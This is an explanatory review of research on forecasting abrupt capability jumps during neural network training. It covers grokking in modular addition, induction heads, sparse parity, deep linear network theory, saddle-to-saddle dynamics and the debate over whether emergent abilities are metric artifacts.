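# Mechanistic progress measures as predictors of phase transitions during training

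## What is a phase transition in training, and what would count as predicting one?

A phase transition, which some researchers call a "phase change", is an abrupt change during training in what a neural network can do or how it computes. A large network's average error tends to fall smoothly, but particular abilities, such as adding numbers or continuing a sequence from earlier in a text, sometimes develop suddenly. Developers would like advance notice of these changes, especially when the new abilities could do harm. Since 2022, some researchers have looked for early signs in quantities measured inside the network that change gradually while performance stays flat.

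### Networks, training and transformers

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters or weights. Training starts from random parameters, and a number known as the seed fixes the random choices, so two runs with the same settings and different seeds produce different networks. At each training step the computer takes a batch of examples, measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers (the loss), and shifts the parameters slightly so as to lower it. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, give the standard rule, which in condensed notation reads:

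θₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ) θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

θₜ stands for all the parameters after t steps, L for the average loss on the batch, and ∇L for its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate η sets the step size. λ is the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step. Weights that do nothing to lower the loss therefore shrink toward zero, which will be important for grokking.

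A network can reach low loss on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers hold back other examples as test data. A network that does well on the test data generalises. They also save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints. The spacing of the checkpoints limits what researchers can see later. The Pythia models, a family of openly released language models, have checkpoints at initialisation, at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000 (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*). With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, a change that takes 200 steps in the middle of the run looks instantaneous.

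Nearly all the networks discussed below are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or symbols). An embedding turns each token into a list of numbers. Attention heads then move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns a weight to every position it can read from and brings in information from those with high weight. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the numbers at each position separately. The transformer then outputs logits, one score for each possible next token, which a fixed formula converts into probabilities. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses about the smallest transformer that has all these parts: embeddings of 128 numbers, one transformer layer with four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512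 units, and 113 logits for 113 possible answers.

A circuit is a set of connected components in a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to find circuits by reverse engineering the network, usually by deleting a component (ablation) or copying its activity from one run of the network into another (patching).

### Three cases

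In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalises to unseen data only much later, and abruptly. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113. It soon got every training example right, but reached near-perfect test accuracy only after around 10,000 passes through the data. They worked out the algorithm in its weights, which adds numbers using sine and cosine waves, and used it to derive quantities that change well before test accuracy jumps.

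An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, so after A B C A B the model expects C. According to the mechanistic interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), these heads form in a narrow window early in a language model's training, when the loss curve shows a small bump and the model becomes much better at using long contexts.

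Researchers who study the learning coefficient divide a training run into developmental stages without first choosing an ability to track. They estimate how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current parameters (roughly, how much room the parameters have to move without raising the loss) and mark a boundary between stages wherever that estimate levels off.

The definition at the start of this section covers both behaviour and internal computation because the two need not change together. An ability can appear suddenly even though the mechanism behind it developed slowly. Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" just as broadly for the same reason.

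### Progress measures

The idea of a hidden progress measure comes from Barak and colleagues. They trained networks on sparse parity, a task in which the input is a string of bits and the answer depends on whether a few particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The network has to learn which bits matter. A guess containing most of the right bits correlates with the answer no better than a guess containing none of them, so accuracy doesn't show whether the network is getting closer. In most of their experiments, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Training was making progress during the plateau rather than searching at random. The weights moved away from their starting values throughout, and the theoretical analysis showed that each step slightly amplifies the weights on the relevant bits.

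Nanda and colleagues define a progress measure by three conditions. It precedes the phase transition, is causally linked to it, and varies more smoothly than the transition does. A quantity can easily meet some of these conditions without the others. The number of training steps elapsed precedes every jump and rises smoothly, but it rises the same way in runs with no jump. A quantity that belongs to the mechanism but changes only at the moment of the jump gives no advance warning. An internal structure that forms abruptly before the transition fails the smoothness condition, though it might still be an excellent warning sign. If the later ability depends on that structure, the structure is a precursor.

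The causal condition is the hardest to check. Correlations across checkpoints are easy to find because many quantities change during training, most of them in one direction. Interventions give better evidence. Deleting the components that the measure tracks should remove the ability, and installing them early should make the ability appear early too.

A measure that meets all three conditions may still not yield a forecast. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive the measure from the completed mechanism at the end of training, then compute it on checkpoints saved earlier. They can use a rising curve to predict when the jump will occur only if they already know what value the measure will have at that point. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they lack "a general notion of criticality" that would let them predict when the transition will happen from their own measures.

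### Five things called prediction

The word "prediction" covers at least five different achievements in this literature, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

The least demanding form of prediction is to explain a finished run. A researcher has all the checkpoints, knows when the jump came, and finds a quantity that changed beforehand. This can reveal a lot about mechanism, but with many candidate quantities and only one jump to match, some candidate will fit by luck. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence linking internal changes to later behaviour is retrospective in this way.

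*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) uses the term "nowcast" for detecting a jump as it happens. Howe trained 30 small transformers and found a rule, based on training loss alone, that ranked them almost perfectly by when they acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). However, the rule fired a median of only 50 steps before the event, in runs where the event occurred after more than 5,000 steps. Because a near-perfect correlation can come with almost no warning, Howe insists on reporting the correlation and the warning time together.

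A prediction might cover only whether a jump will happen, not when. Even that is useful to anyone deciding whether to keep paying for a training run.

A formula can also give the date of the transition from the training configuration (the batch size, context length, learning rate and data statistics). All of these are known before the first step, so the formula gives the longest notice possible. It also gives the same date for every run with that configuration.

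Runs with the same configuration can acquire an ability at different times. Howe's 30 transformers differed only in their seed, but they acquired induction anywhere between step 5,650 and step 7,400. Baherwani and colleagues examined ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found that models learned the same task at scattered points in training, and that some of the smaller models never learned it. A forecaster who wants to predict when the jump will happen in a particular run has to measure something in that run. This is the most specific of the five achievements, but it gives less notice than a formula based on the configuration, because part of the run must pass before there is anything to measure.

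Any of the last three can be tested prospectively by fixing the forecast before the outcome is known. Howe's strict version requires freezing every constant in the rule, putting the rule on a time-stamped record, training new networks, and scoring the rule once.

### Lead time and false alarms

Suppose a monitor tracks some internal quantity and raises an alarm, at most once per run, when the quantity crosses a threshold. The table lists eight invented runs, each of which ended at step 10,000.

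| Run | Alarm at step | Ability appears at step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 5,000 | lead time 1,000 |
| B | 4,700 | 5,900 | lead time 1,200 |
| C | 6,150 | 6,200 | lead time 50 |
| D | none | 5,500 | miss |
| E | 7,300 | 7,000 | too late, no credit |
| F | 3,900 | never | false alarm |
| G | none | never | correct silence |
| H | none | never | correct silence |

Lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the event. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the ability in which the monitor fired, here one in three. The two trade off, because a lower threshold would bring the alarms in A and B forward and might produce a timely alarm in D, but it might also cause false alarms in G and H. A monitor that fires at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead times but a false-alarm rate of 100%, so a lead time means little without the false-alarm rate.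 Howe caps that rate at 5% and chooses thresholds only on runs set aside for the purpose.

Filling in such a table requires defining "appears" and "never". Howe at first dated the event by when a run reached half of its own maximum score, but a stray value late in training silently corrupted the dates for one set of models. Howe then switched to an absolute criterion, the same for every run. "Never" is ambiguous because a run may end before the ability has had time to form. If run F would have acquired the ability at step 12,000, the alarm was right and the run was too short. Howe therefore distinguishes runs that ran out of time from runs in which the ability cannot form, and deliberately builds some of the latter, for example by removing the training data that the ability depends on.

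Three negative runs are far too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Even if none of ten negative runs triggers a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Are the jumps real?

Predicting a jump presupposes that one occurs, and there is a serious argument that many reported jumps come from how researchers measure performance. The argument arose over model size rather than training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and inferred that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that a smooth improvement can look like a jump if the metric distorts it.

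Exact-match scoring can make a steady rise in per-token accuracy look like a long flat stretch followed by a leap. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of an exact match is p¹⁰. When per-token accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.65, exact match rises from 0.001 to 0.013, and both values would probably look like zero on a test of a hundred questions. When per-token accuracy later rises by the same amount, from 0.80 to 0.95, exact match rises from 0.11 to 0.60. The expected number of wrong tokens falls by 1.5 in both cases, from 5 to 3.5 and from 2 to 0.5, so a plot of that number would show no leap.

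Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, but assuming independence reproduces the published curves well enough. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, they found that more than 92% of the abilities hand-labelled as emergent appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks or nothing. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by the number of token edits needed to correct them, the sharp curves became smooth. They also made an ability appear emergent in image networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

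The same algebra applies when the horizontal axis is training steps, which could undermine the whole case for studying a model's internals. If a jump is just p¹⁰, a forecaster can track p and raise it to the tenth power without knowing anything about circuits. However, the paper concludes only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly leaves open that language models have other emergent abilities.

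Some replies question whether a smoother metric is always better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) considers models that give the same probabilities whatever the question. On four-option questions whose correct answers are evenly distributed, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option has a Brier score (a squared-error measure, lower being better) of 1.5. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, half as much, even though neither model has learned anything about the questions. A continuous metric can therefore improve steadily for reasons unrelated to the ability, which can hide a real jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) treats the dispute as partly about what it means to have mastered a task. The original curves are also disputed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a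 survey, finds that discontinuities remain after the change of metric in modular arithmetic and French–English translation, among other tasks.

Comparisons across model sizes use only a handful of models, though, so they are weak evidence on this question. Single training runs are better because researchers can inspect them at many points. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that the smooth average loss is misleading, because if many examples each show a sharp drop in loss at different times, the average declines gently. They followed the loss on individual examples, split it further by direction of movement in parameter space, and grouped the examples whose curves moved together. In a network learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping by loss alone recovered the digit positions, and the finer split also recovered the skill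 of carrying. Loss is a continuous metric, so the objection about harsh scoring does not apply here. Their definition of when a breakthrough starts is less convincing. They use the moment of greatest acceleration, which even a gentle curve has, so the groups they found are more convincing than the times they assign to breakthroughs.

Baherwani and colleagues found that the probability Pythia models gave to the correct next token stayed very small, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. This jump does not by itself establish an abrupt change in the model, because probability is an exponential function of loss. If the loss falls at an even pace from 8 to 0, the probability is 0.0003 at the start and still only 0.02 halfway, and nearly all of the rise comes near the end. The attention patterns are stronger evidence, because they changed between the same two checkpoints from nearly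 uniform to sharply focused on the relevant tokens. The researchers recovered most of the missing performance by patching the later patterns into the earlier model for the sixteen heads with the largest effect. In a synthetic task where they knew the correct attention pattern, the loss on single output tokens also fell in abrupt steps, and one such step coincided with two heads settling on the right inputs.

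Language models also provide evidence on a logarithmic scale. Howe measured how much a Pythia model's loss improves on a random sequence it has already seen once. The gain was 0.022 nats (natural-log units) at about 1.07 billion training tokens and 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint Howe examined, around 2.1 billion. This jump occurred between steps 512 and 1,000 of a 143,000-step run, and it can't be an artifact of a thresholded score because loss is continuous.

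Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, and that nobody yet has a general way to tell which changes in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism. In grokking, test loss drops suddenly even though it is a continuous metric, and the circuit responsible has by then been forming for thousands of passes through the data. A progress measure is useful for forecasting only because the circuit starts to form well before the loss drops.

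## When can theory calculate the time of a jump in advance?

For a few simple networks, researchers can solve the equations of training and calculate when the jump will happen from the training data, the learning rate and the starting weights alone. In the simplest of these cases, they also know in advance what value the progress measure will have at the jump, which Nanda and colleagues did not.

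### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear step in between. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but it learns differently because the gradient for each matrix depends on the current values of the others. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solved the training equations for a network with two weight matrices.

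The calculation begins with the correlations between inputs and desired outputs, which anyone can compute from the training data. Singular value decomposition splits these correlations into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two patterns are correlated. In a dataset of animals and their features, a strong mode might link being a bird with having wings and feathers.

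Let a be the amount of a mode that the network has picked up so far. It is the product of two weights, one in each matrix, and each weight grows in proportion to the other weight times the remaining error, s − a. If the two weights start out equal, this gives

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where t counts passes through the training data and τ is one divided by the learning rate. While a is small, its growth is proportional to a itself, so it rises exponentially. Growth stops as a approaches s. The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at a₀:

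a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Setting a(t) equal to s/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half of the mode:

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

The table works this out for three modes with τ = 1.

| Mode strength s | Half learned, a₀ = 0.001 | Half learned, a₀ = 0.000001 | Time to rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 13.1 | 4.4 |

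Stronger modes rise first. Making a₀ a thousand times smaller roughly doubles the time before each mode rises, but doesn't change how long the rise takes. With a₀ = 0.001 the three rises overlap slightly, whereas with a₀ = 0.000001 clear plateaus separate them. Multiplying by τ converts these numbers to training time. At a learning rate of 0.0005, the times in the first column become about 3,800, 6,900 and 12,400 passes.

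Here a is a progress measure in the full sense. For the mode of strength 1 with a₀ = 0.001, a grows more than fiftyfold by t = 2, from 0.001 to 0.052, while the squared error on that mode falls by only about a tenth. The logarithm of a rises in a nearly straight line during this time, so a researcher who measured a at two early checkpoints could extend the line to the point where a equals s and predict almost exactly when the mode will be half learned.

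The formula assumes squared error, a very small learning rate, uncorrelated inputs, and starting weights arranged so that the modes don't interfere. That arrangement is artificial, so Saxe and colleagues also simulated linear networks from small random weights. The curves stayed close to the formula, with some delay because the modes competed. A network with a nonlinear activation function (tanh) behaved similarly on the same task. But they warn that this agreement probably depends on the task, and that the formula should become inaccurate once a network is no longer approximately linear.

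### Plateaus as passages near saddle points

A saddle point is a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. In the linear networks above, every point where the gradient is zero is either a best solution or a saddle. Training therefore can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, but it slows greatly near a saddle.

In the three-mode example, suppose the network has learned the mode of strength 2 and the other two are still close to zero. If they were exactly zero, they would receive no gradient and the network would stay there forever. Because they are slightly above zero, they grow exponentially, but from such small values that the loss looks flat. Eventually the mode of strength 1 grows large enough that the loss visibly drops, and the network approaches the next saddle, where only the weakest mode is missing. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle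 dynamics.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains why nonlinear networks can behave this way too. If a narrow network is at a point where its gradient is zero, and we add a unit (a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head) whose weights are all zero, the wider network computes the same function and its gradient is also zero. The best solution of each narrower network therefore reappears as a stationary point of the wider one, usually a saddle. On a plateau, the wide network computes a function that a narrower network could compute, and at each jump it starts using one or a few more units.

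In linear networks, the timing of a jump depends on the strengths of the modes, which come from the data. In linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer without softmax, it depends mostly on the random starting weights. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v², with solution v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). A head that starts at v₀ = 0.010 reaches 1 at t = 99, when a head that started at 0.008 has only reached about 0.04. Two runs on the same data could therefore jump at different times, and a forecaster would have to look at the starting weights to tell them apart.

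Zhang and colleagues tested this distinction in simulations. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention, since the largest starting values then lie closer together, but widening a linear network made little difference. Giving all the modes equal strength removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, and only shortened them in linear self-attention. The theory correctly predicted whether plateaus would get longer or shorter, but these predictions don't give the time of any jump.

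Saddle points also appear in work on transitions that happen as the penalty on large weights changes, rather than over training time. In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) gradually raised this penalty in networks that classify handwritten digits. They found five pronounced transitions, at which the networks lost the ability to recognise particular digits. Because they trained each network to convergence before raising the penalty again, their result can't be used to predict when a jump would occur in a single training run.

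### Sparse parity and hidden progress

In sparse parity, the answer is the product of k relevant bits among n random input bits, each written as +1 or −1. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of relevant bits. No single bit correlates with the answer, so the correlations used to calculate jump times in linear networks are all zero.

The gradient nevertheless differs between relevant and irrelevant inputs from the first step. Barak and colleagues consider a single neuron, with all weights starting at 1, that initially outputs the sum of its inputs when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Their loss rewards agreement between the output and the answer. The gradient for input i then depends on the average of the answer times input i, over the cases where most inputs are +1. If input i is relevant, it occurs twice in that product and cancels, leaving a product of k − 1 inputs.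 If it is irrelevant, the product has k + 1 inputs. When k is small compared with n, a majority vote of the inputs correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so the relevant weights get a larger gradient.

With five inputs, two of them relevant, one can calculate the first training step by hand. This step raises the weight on each relevant input by 0.1875 times the learning rate and lowers each of the other three weights by 0.0625 times the learning rate. With n inputs, k of them relevant, the difference between these two changes shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2) as n grows, so detecting it above the noise takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples.

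Many such steps add up. For their progress measure, Barak and colleagues took the largest change in any single weight since the start of training:

ρ(t) = maxᵢ |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|

A steady push moves a weight in proportion to t, whereas random noise moves it only in proportion to √t, so the relevant weights eventually stand out. In the paper's plots, ρ rises while loss and accuracy stay flat, which is the "hidden progress" of the title. It rises differently when the network trains on pure noise. Computing ρ doesn't require knowing which inputs matter, so one could track it in a live run. But the paper doesn't work out how ρ grows or what value it has when accuracy jumps, so ρ shows that a run is making progress but not when the jump will come. Under the paper's definition, a progress measure need only carry some information about the time remaining, which is a weaker requirement than the three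 conditions of Nanda and colleagues.

The experiments covered 15 network designs, including ordinary two-layer networks and single neurons with unusual activation functions. Given a suitable learning rate, each design reached 100% accuracy in at least 5 of 25 trials for every combination of 10, 20 or 30 inputs with 2, 3 or 4 relevant ones. A small transformer also learned the task, but less reliably, and only with batches of at least 16 examples.

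Three observations count against the idea that training finds the answer by chance. A random search is more likely to end on its first try than on any particular later one, yet in a million trials no network succeeded near the start. Very wide networks didn't finish proportionally sooner, as they would if each neuron were searching separately. And networks with the same starting weights but different training examples had similar learning times. This last result is encouraging for forecasting because it means the starting weights largely determine the learning time, although nobody has a formula for calculating it from the weights in these networks.

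Learning time on small problems grew roughly as n^(αk), where α is a small constant that depends on the design. The exponent increased for larger n, so someone who extrapolated from small problems would have predicted the jump too early.

Barak and colleagues calculated the exact time of the jump for an idealised network, the disjoint-PolyNet. It divides the inputs into k blocks with one relevant input in each, computes a weighted sum for each block, and multiplies the sums together. If all weights start at 1 and the learning rate is vanishingly small, the weight v on each relevant input follows dv/dt = v^(k−1), and the other weights don't change. For k = 4, the solution is v = 1/√(1 − 2t), which becomes infinite at t = 0.5. If each block has 100 inputs, the error is still about 49% when v reaches 4.9, at t ≈ 0.48. The network therefore does barely better than guessing for about 96% of the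 time before the jump. Throughout that time, 1/v² falls linearly towards zero, which it reaches at the jump, so two early measurements of v would be enough to predict when the jump will happen.

Some networks have no plateau to predict. On the same task and with the same kind of training, very wide networks with polynomial activation functions improved steadily from the start when trained on large batches.

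### Deeper networks

Extra layers lengthen the wait when the starting weights are small, because each layer shrinks the signal again. The growth equation of Saxe and colleagues for a linear network with N weight matrices is

τ da/dt = N a^(2−2/N) (s − a)

For N = 2, this is the equation given earlier. For larger N, a small a grows more slowly at first and then accelerates faster than exponentially.

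Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extend this to networks with smooth nonlinear activations. They start the first r layers at a small scale ε and the remaining layers at ordinary scale, and calculate how long the network takes to leave the first plateau. The data enter through one number, Γ, the overall strength of the linear correlation between the inputs and the target. For a given problem, the escape time scales as

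- 1/Γ when r = 1
- (1/Γ) · ln(1/ε) when r = 2
- (1/Γ) · ε^(−(r−2)) when r is 3 or more

Dividing ε by ten adds a fixed delay when two layers are small, but multiplies the wait by about ten when three are small and by about a hundred when four are. The network's total depth affects only the constant factor in the wait.

The theory does not determine that constant, so Rawal and DeWeese fitted it to the escape times at the smallest ε for each r from 1 to 6. They then predicted the escape times for other values of ε and found close agreement across 12 random starts. This is closer to a real forecast than anything else in this section, because they did not use the predicted times to fit the constant. However, networks with the smallest ε escape most slowly, so they were predicting faster escapes from the slowest ones, while a developer would want to predict a long run from short ones. The simulations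 also followed the exact average gradient, without the noise of random batches.

The formula covers only the first escape, and it requires Γ to be above zero, which rules out sparse parity. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* analyzes such targets using the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network must discover at once. In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ the network can find one input at a time, so the leap is 1. The parity x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. The paper conjectures that with d inputs, learning time grows as d² when the leap is 1 or 2 and as d to the power of the leap when it is larger, ignoring logarithmic factors. This growth rate does not give the time at which a jump will occur. The proof covers a class of functions on two-layer networks, under technical conditions on the training.

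*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* describes the direction in which a deep network with ReLU activations leaves the first saddle during training. Along the best escape direction, one pattern dominates the weight matrix of each deeper layer. The paper suggests that these networks then visit further saddles, but its theorems cover only the first escape.

### Which assumptions fail in practical transformers

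All the exact times above depend on knowing the structure of the data. For a linear network, decomposing one correlation matrix is enough, and for sparse parity the researcher wrote the rule. Nobody can break next-token prediction on ordinary text into separate modes and compute the strength of each.

The formulas also need starting weights that keep the equations simple, usually very small ones. Zhang and colleagues found that larger random weights shortened the plateaus, because training no longer passed as close to the saddles. Barak and colleagues saw plateaus even with standard initialisations, but they had no formula for the time of the jump in that setting.

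Zhang and colleagues analyse the training dynamics of two-layer networks and attention without softmax. A transformer combines attention with MLP layers and with skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged. Zhang and colleagues leave open which of a transformer's layers would take on new units at each jump. Practical training also departs from the equations by using large steps on noisy batches, a learning rate that changes during the run, and usually the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step for each parameter separately. Language models also train on cross-entropy rather than squared error.

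Most of these calculations also leave out weight decay, and they assume either unlimited fresh examples or a network that simply fits its training set. Barak and colleagues produced grokking on sparse parity with a limited training set. More weight decay helped the network generalise from fewer examples, but too much prevented it from learning at all. They had no equation for the delay between fitting the training set and generalising. Nanda and colleagues, who worked backwards from the trained network, had none for modular addition either.

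## How did reverse engineering modular addition produce progress measures?

Nanda and colleagues derived their progress measures by working out how a trained network does modular addition, then looking for the same computation in checkpoints from earlier in its training.

### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables of mathematical operations. Each table gives the result of an operation, such as division modulo 97, for every pair of inputs. They trained the network on part of the table and tested it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it can learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the equations.

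When a network was trained on half the table for division modulo 97, its training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely moved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell, so anyone monitoring it would have had good reason to stop the run.

The delay before generalisation depended heavily on the amount of training data. When a network learning to compose permutations of five objects trained on 25–30% of the table, 1% less data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, so it was of little use for predicting when the network would generalise. Weight decay helped more than any other change to the training method, and with it the network needed less than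 half as much data as with most of the others.

Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of networks that had learned modular addition. In some of the plots, the numbers lay on a circle, in the order one gets by repeatedly adding 8. The circle was an early clue to how the networks add.

### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues used addition modulo 113, which wraps around like a clock with 113 hours, so 50 + 70 gives 7. Their one-layer transformer reads two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. It lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Each epoch was a single training step because every step used the whole training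 set.

The embedding turns each number a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), for a few different values of w. Each w equals 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Each pair is a point on a circle, k·a/113 turns from the starting point. Adding 113 to a adds k complete turns and ends at the same point, so numbers that are equal modulo 113 share a point.

The network then adds the two angles, using the standard identities:

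cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This requires multiplying a function of a by a function of b. A linear layer can't do that, but an attention head can, because it multiplies the information it brings in by an attention weight, and here both depend on the inputs. Two of the four heads do part of the multiplication this way. The other two mainly amplify the embeddings, and the MLP layer completes the calculation.

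Finally, the output layers compute a score for each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this step only requires multiplying by them and adding the results. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

One frequency would be enough, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 14, an answer 8 places away from the right one scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost one full turn. The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies. In the run that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, these key frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives the score from each frequency, with equal weights.

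| Distance from the right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The five waves peak together only at the right answer. For 50 + 70, the answer 7 gets a sum of 5, while its neighbour 8 gets −1.97. The next-highest sums are 2.59, for the answers 16 places away on either side. The network gives each frequency its own weight and scales up the total. If it multiplied the sums in the table by 7, the right answer would be about 20 million times as probable as either of those two answers.

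Nanda and colleagues established what the MLP layer computes, but not how its units compute it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this for a similar transformer that always attends equally to both numbers and learns a variant of the algorithm. Each unit contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The gap in the original account doesn't affect the progress measures, because they use the network's outputs and the overall structure of its weights.

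### The evidence for this algorithm

Periodic patterns appear throughout the trained network. Of the 56 distinct frequencies (k and 113 − k describe the same circle), the embedding has a sizeable component at only six, and the later layers make significant use of five. The attention weights and the activity of individual MLP units are also periodic in a and b.

The weights closely match the formulas. The neuron-logit map, the matrix that converts MLP activity into logits, has ten important directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five key frequencies. Subtracting them leaves less than 0.55% of the size of the matrix. Along these ten directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explain 93–98% of the variance in MLP activity. A weighted sum of the five waves cos(w(a + b − c)) explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

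For 433 of the 512 MLP units, a formula made from sines and cosines at one frequency also explains more than 85% of the variance in the unit's activity. Replacing the activity of all 433 with their formulas raised the test loss by only 3%.

Ablation is the most convincing evidence because it tests whether the network depends on these waves. Removing any one key frequency from the logits substantially increased the loss. Removing all ten directions from the MLP activity raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key frequencies, test loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. The improvement hardly matters because both losses are so close to zero, but the network evidently doesn't need the other Fourier components, which make up more than 99% of the total.

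Four further runs with different seeds gave the same results, except that each used three or four key frequencies of its own.

### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Researchers can apply the same ablations to any checkpoint, which turns them into measurements of progress.

To compute restricted loss, one runs a checkpoint on all 12,769 pairs, which gives a 113 × 113 grid for each possible answer, with one logit for every combination of a and b. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites each grid as a sum of waves. One keeps the constant term and the waves that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies, sets the rest to zero, transforms back and calculates the loss. A low value means that the key frequencies alone are enough to produce the right answers.

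Excluded loss reverses the procedure by removing the key frequencies and keeping everything else. It uses only the training pairs, because without the key frequencies the network cannot generalise, and the loss on unseen pairs would be high throughout training. On training pairs, excluded loss starts to fall as soon as the network memorises. Nanda and colleagues expected a memorised answer to be spread across many frequencies, so that removing a few would do little damage. Excluded loss rises once the network relies on the Fourier algorithm for those same pairs, because the algorithm depends on the key frequencies.

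They also tracked two simpler quantities. They calculated the Gini coefficient of the frequency strengths in the embedding and in the neuron-logit map. It is close to 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a few dominate. They also calculated the sum of squared weights, which measures the overall size of the parameters.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

The curves divide the main run into three phases, after which the network stays stable.

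| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat and low | flat and low |
| Test loss | high | flat and high | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | roughly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | – | falls smoothly | falls sharply |

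Test performance jumps during cleanup, after the circuit has formed. Until then, the network contains both the Fourier circuit and the memorised answers, which only add noise on unseen pairs. When Nanda and colleagues removed that noise by keeping only the key frequencies, the network's accuracy during training improved. The network had therefore learned to generalise before its test accuracy showed it.

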